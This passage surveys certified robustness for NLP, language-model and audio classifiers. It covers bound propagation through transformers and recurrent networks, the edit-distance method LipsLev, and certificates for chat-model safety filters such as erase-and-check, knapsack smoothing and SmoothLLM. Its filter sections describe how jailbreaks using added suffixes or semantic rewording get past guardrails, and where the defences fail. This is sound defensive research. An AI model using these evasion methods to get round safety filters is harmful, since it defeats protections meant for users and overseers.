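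The exhaustive check is also an exact certificate. With three synonym swaps, no SST sentence had more than 5,136 altered versions, so a defender could run any model, even a large transformer, on all of them. This soon becomes impractical for typos. Three typos gave up to 1.4 million versions of an SST sentence, and two gave up to 260,282 versions of an AG News item.

### What attention adds

Transformers, the networks behind BERT and other modern language models, are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply uncertain values by each other. A convolutional layer multiplies uncertain inputs only by fixed weights. An attention layer compares each pair of words by multiplying two vectors computed from the text, turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses these weights to average a third set of vectors.

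Suppose x lies between 1 and 3, and y between 2 and 4. Intervals put their product between 2 and 12. But if both values depend on the same word, so that y always equals 5 − x, the true range is only 4 to 6.25. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, keep track of such dependence by bounding each product with linear functions. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, then

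l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

In the example, this puts xy between 2x + y − 2 and 4x + y − 4. Substituting y = 5 − x gives a range of 4 to 10, where the lower bound is exact but the upper bound is still loose.

Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If two words have scores between −1 and 1, intervals allow each weight to be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, even when the scores are always equal and both weights are therefore 0.5. Shi and colleagues bound the exponential and the reciprocal with straight lines, then treat the division as another product.

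Layer normalisation also divides by a standard deviation that is itself uncertain. Shi and colleagues removed this division from their networks, with little effect on accuracy. A defender who wants these tighter bounds must therefore train a modified transformer.

Attention also makes every position depend on every other, so tracing the bounds backwards through the whole network is slow. Shi and colleagues compute the bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards elsewhere. On a small model this reduced the time from about 140 seconds to 26, and the radii were almost identical.

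The table shows average l2 radii for a change to one word's embedding. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that changes the prediction. Yelp is a dataset of business reviews.

| Data | Layers | IBP | Linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
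| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer shrinks the IBP radius by a factor of at least 300, but the linear radius by a factor of only 1.4 to 3.2. The gap between the linear radius and the last column may overstate how loose the linear bounds are, because a point that doesn't correspond to any word could change the prediction at a shorter distance. Each figure comes from only ten sentences, and the networks had ordinary training.

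Shi and colleagues left out BERT because it was too hard to bound tightly. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that plain IBP gave no usable result on BERT.

In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced DeepT, a system that replaces the linear bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same unknown can then cancel exactly, which isn't possible with separate intervals. DeepT extended zonotopes to l1 and l2 limits and certified average radii 28 times larger than the previous best. It was also the first system to certify transformers on long texts in which the attacker can replace every word with a synonym. Checking every version of these texts would take 100 to 1,000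 times as long as certifying them.

Progress since then has been slow. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes the field as at a very early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which certifies findings about a network's internal workings instead of its predictions, illustrates the difficulty. In a small four-layer transformer, passing a set of values through the layers one at a time certified 12.5% of the findings at layer 2 and none at layer 3. A linear approximation of all the earlier layers together avoided this drop. But the paper estimates the approximation's error from 30 sampled points, which can miss the largest error, so the result is weaker than a proof.

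### Recurrent networks and contexts of any length

Jia and colleagues certified fewer reviews with the LSTM than with the CNN, and they suggest that the LSTM's long chain of computation makes loose intervals even looser. A recurrent network updates a stored state at every word, and the intervals around that state keep growing even though the state itself may no longer depend on earlier words.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* shows that whether the bounds keep widening as the text gets longer depends on how the network updates its state. In Mamba, minGRU and some versions of S4D, the update multiplies each stored number by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a new input, and neither the factor nor the input depends on the state. Because the factor can't be negative, the lower limit stays below the upper one, and the recurrence adds no looseness. For example, if the factor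 is 0.9 and each input is uncertain by 0.01, the state's uncertainty never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text is.

Other versions of S4D also rotate the state, so they need disks instead of boxes. In LSTMs and GRUs, the factors depend on the state, and boxes fail quickly. When the attacker could alter only one word's embedding, moving that word 16 steps back reduced the certified radius by a factor of at least 8,000. At 128 steps, boxes certified no document. CROWN's linear bounds still gave useful radii at 64 steps, but each bound took almost three minutes.

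For the simpler recurrences, the paper certifies a document that follows any number of copies of a chosen text, including none. The attacker may swap synonyms in the document and separately in each copy. A single calculation covers every number of copies because the box bounding the state converges to a limit.

Ordinary certified training doesn't prepare a network for this, because a stored number that fades very slowly accumulates little uncertainty over a 512-word training review but can accumulate much more over a longer text. Adding the unbounded certificate to the training loss corrects this. A minGRU network trained this way classified 83.7% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, and the certificate for any number of copies covered 72.2% of reviews, only 2.8 points fewer than without the added text. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell below 78%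 in two of three training runs.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen text. The paper also tried to certify every possible context made from a given set of words. With a single repeated word, this covered 75.7% of documents for minGRU and 85.5% for Mamba, but with eight words it covered none. Robustness to long contexts also came partly from forgetting, because the networks' memory faded over about 512 words and kept no detectable trace of a document 4,096 words later.

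### Insertions, deletions and LipsLev

Position-by-position boxes fail against insertions and deletions for the same reason masking does, and IBP also requires inputs of a fixed length. If the box at each position were wide enough for any character, the boxes together would contain every text of that length. The defender could run the early layers on each edited text and put one box around the pooled results, but this takes as long as running the whole network on each text.

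Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead bound a Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. Their method, LipsLev, uses a CNN that reads single characters and sums its outputs over all positions. To track how an edit affects each layer, they extend edit distance to sequences of vectors. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm.

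They assign a constant to each part of the network:

- For the embedding, it is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two, whichever is greater.
- For a convolution, it is the sum of the norms of the weight matrices for the positions in its window.
- For the final layer, it is the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

The product G of the layers' constants is meant to limit how far one edit can move the margin, so the certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. During training, each layer is divided by its constant to keep G at or below 1. A margin of 2.3 then certifies at least two edits.

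The table gives the LipsLev results for the norm that certified the most texts at one edit. All the networks have one convolutional layer. The exhaustive check ran the same network on every text one edit away, up to 85,686 texts for an AG News item.

| Data | Accuracy | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits | Exhaustive check, 1 edit | Seconds per text, LipsLev and exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
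| AG News | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 62.1% | 0.0097, 29 |
| SST | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 45.2% | 0.0022, 2.3 |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 92.0% | 0.014, 979 |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 31.4% | 5.9% | 67.4% | 0.0047, 130 |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues put LipsLev's speedup at four to seven orders of magnitude, though their timings give factors of roughly 900 to 160,000. Limiting G lowers accuracy. The same design without the limit reached 86% to 89% on SST. For a single edit, the exhaustive check certifies more texts than LipsLev and works with any classifier.

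The theorem behind LipsLev also contains an error. Its constant for the convolution is correct for substitutions but can be too small for insertions, which also change which characters share a window. Suppose the alphabet has two letters, with a = 1 and b = 0, and one filter covers 12 letters with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. Let the margin be the sum of the filter's outputs after the ReLU. Under the theorem, one edit can change the margin by at most 12. But in a long text "ababab…", inserting an "a" before an "a" in the middle lowers the margin by 15.

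With a larger alphabet, the same thing can happen for windows of 10 characters, the width used on every dataset except SST. A larger constant is valid, but using it would lower the certified accuracies. The exhaustive results are consistent with all the published figures at one edit, so the trained networks may rarely come near the worst case. Until someone repairs the proof, however, the LipsLev certificates are sound only for substitutions.

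Extending this approach to transformers would be difficult even with a corrected constant. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and most transformers group characters into tokens, so one typo can change several tokens.

### How large the certified models are

| Method | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes over synonyms, Jia and colleagues | Small CNN, 100 units wide | 74.2% of IMDB reviews certified |
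| Convex hull for a few changes, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues | CNN with one convolutional layer | Certificates close to the exhaustive 87.1% on AG News, two typos |
| Linear bounds through attention, Shi and colleagues | Transformer with three layers, 256 units wide | Average l2 radius of 0.173 for one word on SST |
| Boxes for any context length, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* | minGRU with two layers, 64 units wide | 72.2% of IMDB reviews certified |
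| Lipschitz constant in edit distance, Abad Rocamora and colleagues | CNN with one convolutional layer | 38.8% of AG News items at one edit, proved only for substitutions |

The standard BERT model has 12 layers, each 768 units wide. Smoothing, as in SAFER, remains the practical way to certify a model of that size when there are too many possible changes to check one by one.

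## Certifying language models against altered prompts

Large language models such as ChatGPT are much bigger than BERT, and their owners often give access only to the text they produce. Bound propagation needs the network's weights, so a defender without them has to certify the model using smoothing or another method that only runs it. How well these methods work depends on the kind of output.

A label is the easiest output to certify. A language model acts as a text classifier when it is prompted to label a film review as positive or negative. A safety filter, which checks each prompt before it reaches the chat model and blocks harmful ones, also outputs a label. Stronger certificates are possible for safety filters because the attacker wants only one kind of mistake, a harmful prompt labeled safe.

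Generated text is the hardest to certify because there is no fixed list of answers to vote on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Two noisy copies of a prompt rarely produce the same answer, so no answer wins a majority. Each generated token also depends on the ones before it, so changing one can alter everything after it. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider certifying only that the answer doesn't start with "sure", the opening that many attacks aim for, but they point out that this doesn't help against an attack with a different target.

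### Labels: CluCERT

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) present a five-step method for certifying ChatGPT-3.5's labels against an attacker who replaces words.

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the method keeps only the top ones.
2. The noise masks a random share of the remaining words.
3. The method fills each gap with a similar word, mostly from the WordNet dictionary.
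4. A BERT model turns each noisy copy into a vector, and the method groups the vectors into clusters. It discards every copy outside the largest cluster.
5. ChatGPT labels the remaining copies, and the method computes a radius from the vote.

The table gives the average radius, measured in words, over 2,000 inputs per dataset with 1,000 noisy copies of each input. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and GSM8K contains math word problems, where the label is the final number. All four methods use the shortened inputs.

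| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK (gaps left blank) | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise (a language model fills the gaps) | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The proof doesn't cover most of these steps. A masking certificate relies on the original and altered texts giving identical noisy copies whenever the mask hides every changed word. The copies stay identical if the method fills the gaps using only the visible words, but not if it uses dictionary synonyms, which depend on the hidden words. If the attacker replaces "thoughtful" with "rude", the filled copies contain synonyms of "rude", even when the mask hides that word.

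The GSM8K result shows that something is wrong, because a radius of 1 covers a change to any one word, including a number that the answer depends on. A model that solves both the original and the altered problem has to change its answer. Under genuine masking, the vote could meet the condition for this radius only if the model usually found the right answer with that number hidden, perhaps because it had memorised the problem.

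Clustering causes a further error. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies fall in the largest cluster and 570 of these get the label "positive". CluCERT counts this as 95% of the vote, although it is 57% of the copies drawn. Khilji and colleagues found the same mistake in systems that discard uncertain copies. It is harder to fix in CluCERT, because whether a copy is kept depends on the other copies in the sample. Wang and colleagues' theorem that clustering enlarges the radius assumes that clustering raises the winning label's share and lowers the others.

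The formula also contains a factor γ, which reduces how far the attacker can shift the vote. Wang and colleagues set γ to roughly the winning label's share of the vote, assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether the mask hides the changed words. With two labels and a share of 0.8, this lets the certificate tolerate altered words in 37.5% of the copies instead of 30%. The radius counts changes to the shortened input. Changing one word in the user's text could lead the language model to keep a different set of words, which might count as several changes.

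CluCERT's radii are therefore estimates, not certificates. A defender who needs a proof can mask the full text, fill the gaps from the visible words alone, count every copy and set γ to 1.

### Filters: erase-and-check

Attackers often jailbreak a chat model by adding text to a harmful request so that the model answers it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter against such additions without using noise. Its erase-and-check method runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

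Erase-and-check can protect against an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the end of a request. It removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d, and runs a filter on each shortened text. One of these texts must be the original request, whatever the attacker added. If the filter flags the original request, erase-and-check therefore blocks every version with up to d tokens added. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and d = 20, this covers about 10⁹⁴ versions of each request.

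Erase-and-check therefore blocks at least as large a share of harmful requests under attack as the filter flags without any attack. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The language model Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained on other AdvBench requests, flagged all 120 in its test set, though its true miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as 2.5%.

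This certified accuracy doesn't fall as d grows, but the number of texts to check increases. The table gives that number for a received prompt of n = 40 tokens.

| What the attacker may add | Texts to check | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | d |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 611 | nd |
| Up to 6 tokens in any positions | 4.6 million | n^d |
| Up to 20 tokens in any positions | 620 billion | n^d |

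With k separate blocks of up to d tokens, the number of shortened texts to check grows as (nd)^k. Kumar and colleagues timed the method on safe prompts with the DistilBERT filter. Checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 for up to four and 28 for up to six. They also tried faster versions that check only some of the shortened texts. One caught more than 90% of attacked prompts while checking 30% of the texts, but it has no guarantee.

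Each additional text the filter checks is another chance of a false alarm. "How do I kill a process?" is harmless, but a filter might flag it once the last word is removed. If a filter wrongly flagged one safe text in a thousand, and its errors were independent, checking 611 texts per prompt would block 46% of safe prompts. In practice the errors overlap, and training can reduce them. The DistilBERT filter was trained on data that included shortened safe prompts, and erase-and-check with this filter still passed 98.3% of safe prompts when it covered a block of 30 tokens. With Llama 2, accuracy fell faster as the blocks grew, and Kumar and colleagues tested blocks of only up to 12 tokens. Their safe prompts came from ChatGPT, so these figures may not hold for long documents.

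The guarantee covers only additions, because if the attacker also changes or removes a word of the request, none of the shortened texts matches the original.

### Filters: knapsack certificates

Chen and colleagues certify filters against substitutions. They add random noise to the prompt's tokens, have a language model score each noisy copy from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and average the scores. The smoothed filter blocks the prompt if the average is at least a threshold τ. The proof uses the fractional knapsack argument for discrete noise, with the average score as p_A.

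For noise that masks each token with probability β, the bound has the same form as for random deletion. After d substitutions, the average score is at least

p_A − (1 − β^d).

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.000046. With these values, p_A must be just above 0.99 to cover two substitutions and just above 0.9999 to cover four. They drew a million copies per prompt, which limits the radius to 4. They also tested noise that replaces tokens with random ones. The table shows average radii on 50 AdvBench requests.

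| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Estimated limit for an accurate filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (radius in tokens) | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Random tokens (radius in tokens) | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Random characters (radius in characters) | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

The radii are small because a request stops being harmful once someone replaces the few words that make it so, and an accurate filter should then let it through. Chen and colleagues counted these words by hand (last column). On short requests, GPT-4o's certificates are close to the largest possible for this kind of perturbation set.

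The low threshold is a practical problem because the filter has to block a prompt if as few as 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful. At that rate, it takes about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful-looking copy. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from a chat benchmark, and they caution that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero.

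More noise can't fully solve this. Suppose a request's harmful meaning depends on K tokens, and the filter gives a score of 0 whenever the noise hides all of them. Then p_A is at most 1 − β^K, and the certificate can cover d substitutions only if β^d − β^K is at least τ. For K = 3 and d = 1, β − β^3 is at most 0.385, so with a majority threshold of 0.5, masking can't certify even one substitution in such a request at any β.

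Chen and colleagues also report an average radius of 6.41 tokens for Llama-3-8B against suffix attacks, using random tokens and β = 0.25. They attached 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request and added noise to everything after the first ten tokens. The radius counts substitutions in the noisy part, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to any six appended tokens. At β = 1 the radius becomes infinite, because the filter no longer receives any information from the noisy part. Chen and colleagues warn that the infinite radius is misleading, since a short suffix can change what a request means.

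These certificates don't cover insertions or deletions. Using random deletion instead of masking would cover both at the same radius if the filter scored shortened prompts as accurately as masked ones.

### Generated text: SmoothLLM and its successors

*SmoothLLM* (2023) protects the chat model's answers. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and collects an answer to every copy. A judge program labels each answer harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers with the majority label.

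Its guarantee gives the probability that the vote blocks an attack with an added suffix. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) also presents the proof, which assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. Given that assumption, the probability can be found by counting. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 are the attacker's suffix, and the noise changes 24 characters. If k = 6, a single copy has a 97.8% chance of defeating the attack, because that is the chance that at least six of the changed characters are in the suffix. With ten copies, the majority is almost certain to be harmless.

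SmoothLLM needs this assumption because it adds so little noise. When the noise changes 10% of characters, each character of the suffix survives in 90% of the copies. An ordinary smoothing certificate must hold even for a model that misbehaves whenever it sees one particular character, so with a majority vote it couldn't guarantee robustness to even one substitution. *SmoothLLM* calls the assumption "simplifying" and supports it with measurements of existing attacks.

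Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters. They used one attack that searches for effective strings of characters and another that rewrites the request in ordinary language. The success rate fell as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. For the string attack on Llama 2 with randomly placed changes, they fitted the curve

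success rate after k changes = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore use a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. The attack success curve falls below 5% at k = 6. In the example above, the attack then fails on a single copy with probability at least 0.95 × 97.8% = 92.9%. They suggest ten copies for an organisation that wants to block 95% of attacks, although their formula gives 98.6% with only three.

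This calculation treats every attack as equally fragile, but the measured rate is an average over many suffixes. If 5% of suffixes survive almost any noise and the rest always fail, the average is still 5%, but the vote would block only about 95% of attacks however many copies it used. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and they acknowledge that the fitted curve may not apply to other models and attacks.

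Semantic attacks, which rely on meaning, are a particular problem because a misleading story about why the user needs an answer remains readable with typos in it. If such an attack fails only after 30 characters change, but the noise changes only 24, the SmoothLLM formula guarantees no protection. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the prompt, reports that the guarantee fails in this way for semantic attacks.

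*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. After disrupting each copy of the prompt, the system restores it to normal text, for example by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or translating it. The chat model then answers the repaired copies, and the system refuses the prompt if at least half of the answers are refusals. Otherwise it answers the original prompt, so ordinary users don't get replies to garbled prompts.

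Their theorem concerns the probability α that the model refuses a single repaired copy. With N copies, the system refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

For ε = 0.05, this requires α to be at least 0.89 with 10 copies and 0.62 with 100. An exact calculation for 10 copies shows that α needs to be only about 0.70, although Lin and colleagues call their bound tight. More importantly, the theorem is a general fact about majority votes and doesn't show that α is high for any attack. To connect α to the strength of the disruption, Lin and colleagues assume that α rises by at least a fixed amount for each additional percent of the prompt they disrupt. They call this rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a function can change, so it can't guarantee that α rises.

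The guarantees for SmoothLLM and its successors assume that new attacks will behave like past ones. They don't specify a set of altered prompts over which the result must hold, and a new attack could break the assumption without exceeding any stated limit. The erase-and-check and knapsack certificates hold for every attack within a specified set of altered prompts, including attacks that don't exist yet.

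A similar certificate for generated text is possible in principle. Chen and colleagues describe a version in which a judge scores the answer to each noisy prompt as safe or unsafe, and the knapsack argument bounds the average score. They expect it to be difficult in practice. Under the masking formula, the noise must hide at least 95% of the prompt to guarantee a safe answer with probability 0.95 after one substitution, and few answers to such a prompt would be useful. Lin and colleagues avoid this loss of quality by using the noisy answers only to decide whether to refuse. But the chat model then serves as a safety filter, and the certificate covers only its refusals, not the text it writes.

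### Whether the NIST proof rules out such certificates

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) models the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The statement is "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. It is true for most forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them but only finitely many programs of length n or less. If the checker could confirm the statement for some x, a short program could try all prompts and proofs in turn and output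 the first x that the checker confirms. For large n, this program is much shorter than n, which contradicts the statement, so the checker can't confirm it for any x.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. For example, a text search can fully enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing a certain phrase. A second theorem covers models with a limited prompt length, but these have only finitely many forbidden prompts, so a complete list would also be a perfect guardrail, though it would be far too long to write.

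The conclusion is still plausible for real policies, which concern meaning and intent. Vassilev points out that language is ambiguous and that attackers can disguise a request in countless ways, and nobody has a rule that detects every disguise.

NIST's claim is about all possible prompts, so even if it is right, it doesn't conflict with a certificate for a bounded number of edits. Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only requests that its filter already flags, with up to d tokens added. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of the unaltered AdvBench requests, and an attacker who rewords a request until the filter misses it doesn't need to add any tokens.

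NIST recommends that defenders keep searching for prompts that get through, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Erase-and-check fits this advice well because whenever an update makes the filter flag another request, the certificate immediately covers every version of that request with up to d added tokens. Earlier requests stay covered as long as the filter still flags them.

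## Certifying speech and other audio models

A digital recording, unlike a prompt, is a list of numbers that can each change slightly, so Gaussian smoothing works on audio exactly as it does on photographs. The certified l2 radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p_A). But an l2 radius is a poor measure of how loud the change sounds to a listener. Many audio models also return a transcript instead of a label, which makes it difficult to take a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

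### From a radius to decibels

Audio engineers measure a disturbance relative to the signal, in decibels (dB). For a signal x and a disturbance δ, the level is 20·log₁₀(‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂), so a disturbance with a tenth of the signal's amplitude is at −20 dB.

One second of speech with 16,000 samples, values between −1 and 1, and a root-mean-square level of 0.1 has an l2 norm of 0.1 × √16,000 ≈ 12.6. A radius of 0.5 is about 1/25 of that, or −28 dB relative to the speech. Ten seconds of equally loud speech have an l2 norm of 40, so the same radius is only −38 dB.

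*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) treats changes below about −20 to −25 dB as hard to hear. A standard attack needed −27 dB to make the paper's undefended speech recogniser output a sentence of the attacker's choice. A radius of 0.5 would almost cover that attack on a one-second clip, but certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies requires noise with σ of at least 0.13, which is louder than the speech. In general, the certified change is at least 30 dB quieter than the smoothing noise for a one-second clip and 40 dB quieter for a ten-second clip.

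In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting both the radius and the decibels. They certified a small convolutional network on one-second recordings of spoken keywords and five-second recordings of environmental sounds. The percentages are the share of clips classified correctly with a radius above zero.

| σ | Median radius | Keywords | Environmental sounds |
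|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.008 | 92.3%, median −84 dB | 68.7%, median −91 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.064 | 92.1%, median −66 dB | 65.5%, median −73 dB |

Park and colleagues attribute the 7 dB gap between the datasets to different waveform energies. They scale all clips to the same RMS level, so the gap comes entirely from the fivefold difference in length. Every median radius equals 3.20σ, the largest radius they could certify with the 10,000 copies they drew. The vote on a typical clip was therefore unanimous, and the keyword model could probably tolerate more noise.

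Audio systems usually process the waveform before classifying it, and a certificate covers only changes to the representation that the defender adds noise to. Many networks use a log-mel spectrogram, which lists the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band over time. With noise of σ = 0.02 on the spectrogram, Park and colleagues certified 68.4% of environmental sounds, more than with noise on the waveform. But this certificate covers a ball of spectrograms and gives no waveform radius. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so a faint sound in a silent band can change the spectrogram a lot.

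Processing the audio after adding noise doesn't affect the proof, because the processing counts as part of the base classifier, but it can lower accuracy. Clipping the noisy samples to between −1 and 1 reduced the certified share of keywords from 92.3% to 80.1% at σ = 0.0025. The recordings have an RMS level of 1, so clipping cut off the peaks of the speech itself.

Park and colleagues adjust the volume of a clip before adding noise, which may leave a gap in their proof. They compute the adjustment from the clean clip, but a deployed system would have to compute it from the altered one. For changes as small as −66 dB, accounting for this difference shrinks the certified radius by less than 0.03%.

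### Why equal distance doesn't mean equal audibility

A change with an l2 norm of 0.5 is a faint hiss at −28 dB if it is spread evenly over the one-second clip, but a click at half the maximum amplitude if it is concentrated in a single sample. Reversing the sign of every sample makes no audible difference, although the l2 norm of that change is twice that of the recording.

Hearing also depends on what else is in the recording. A loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in time and frequency, and attackers can shape their changes to stay below this masking threshold. Olivier and Raj point out that this makes an attack harder to hear without making it smaller in l2.

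Volume is another example. Turning a recording up by 1 dB is barely noticeable, but it multiplies every sample by 1.12, an l2 change of −18 dB relative to the original. This is far outside the certificates of Park and colleagues. *Certification of Semantic Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extends smoothing to changes described by a parameter and reports the first certificates for volume changes on audio.

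Volume suits this approach because changes in decibels add. Turning a recording up by 2 dB and then 3 dB is the same as turning it up by 5 dB, provided that nothing clips or rounds the samples in between. A defender can therefore change the volume by a random Gaussian number of decibels and use the ordinary formula, without the correction for interpolation that rotated images need. With σ = 3 dB and p_A = 0.99, no volume change of less than about 7 dB can alter the vote.

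### Identifying a speaker

In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues certify systems that identify who is speaking. A neural network turns each recording into a unit vector, and the system returns the enrolled speaker whose reference vector is closest.

Korzh and colleagues average the network's vectors over many noisy copies. Let g be this average, and let c₁ and c₂ be the closest and second-closest reference vectors. They compute

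φ = 1/2 + ⟨g, c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖₂),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. This number is above one half when g is closer to c₁ than to c₂. It is also an average of scores between 0 and 1, one for each noisy copy, so it can replace p_A in the usual formula, which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(φ).

The resulting radii are small. Even if every noisy copy matched c₁ perfectly and c₁ and c₂ were at right angles, φ would be 0.854 and R only 1.05σ, whereas a unanimous vote can give a radius of 3.8σ. Korzh and colleagues used σ = 0.01, three-second clips and 1,118 enrolled speakers, and their plots of certified accuracy cover radii of a few thousandths. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, a perturbation of size 0.003 is 77 dB below the level of the clip.

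They acknowledge that ordinary smoothing over speaker labels gives larger radii. It also works for newly enrolled speakers if each noisy copy votes for the closest reference vector, so averaging the vectors seems to have little advantage.

The guarantee also has two errors, both easy to repair. The first is that the formula checks only the second-closest speaker, although the decision boundary with another speaker may be nearer. Suppose three reference vectors point to 0°, 30° and −60° on a circle, and g points to −10°. The second-closest speaker is at 30°, and the boundary with that speaker is 25° from g, but the boundary with the speaker at −60° is only 20° away. If g has length 0.3, the formula certifies a radius of 0.16σ, although a change of 0.135σ can alter the answer. Computing φ for every other speaker and keeping the smallest value fixes this error and takes no extra runs of the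 network.

The total failure probability is also much higher than the 0.1% error allowed for each estimate. The method estimates the distance to each speaker separately, so by Korzh and colleagues' own formula, the total for 1,118 speakers is 67%. Dividing the allowed error by the number of speakers would fix this, probably with little loss of certified accuracy, which they found hardly depended on the allowed error.

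The certificate covers sounds added to one recording. Another recording of the same person has its own radius. The method doesn't apply directly to speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, or to deepfakes, which don't have to resemble any existing recording.

### Voting on transcripts

A speech recogniser can return any of an enormous number of transcripts. Olivier and Raj found that, even with noise at −15 dB and their most stable models, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, which makes a majority vote over whole transcripts useless.

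They vote on words instead, using ROVER, a system that NIST introduced in 1997 to combine several speech recognisers. ROVER aligns the transcripts and picks the most frequent word at each position. The table shows the word error rate of DeepSpeech2, a standard recogniser, on recordings of people reading books aloud. This rate is the number of word edits needed to correct a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct one. Without noise, the error rate was 9.7%.

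| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote, 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| Averaging the network's scores, 100 copies | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER, 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| ROVER, 16 copies, network trained on noise | 9% | 12% |

With noise training and σ = 0.02, the targeted attack needed −8 dB instead of −27 dB. This is a clear improvement in practice, but it was measured against only one attack.

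For a certificate, Olivier and Raj choose a transcript s and a limit k on the word error rate. A noisy copy of the audio counts as "close" if its transcript is within k of s. This makes certification a two-class problem, so if a share p of the copies is close, the l2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). Within that radius, more than half of the noisy transcripts stay close to s.

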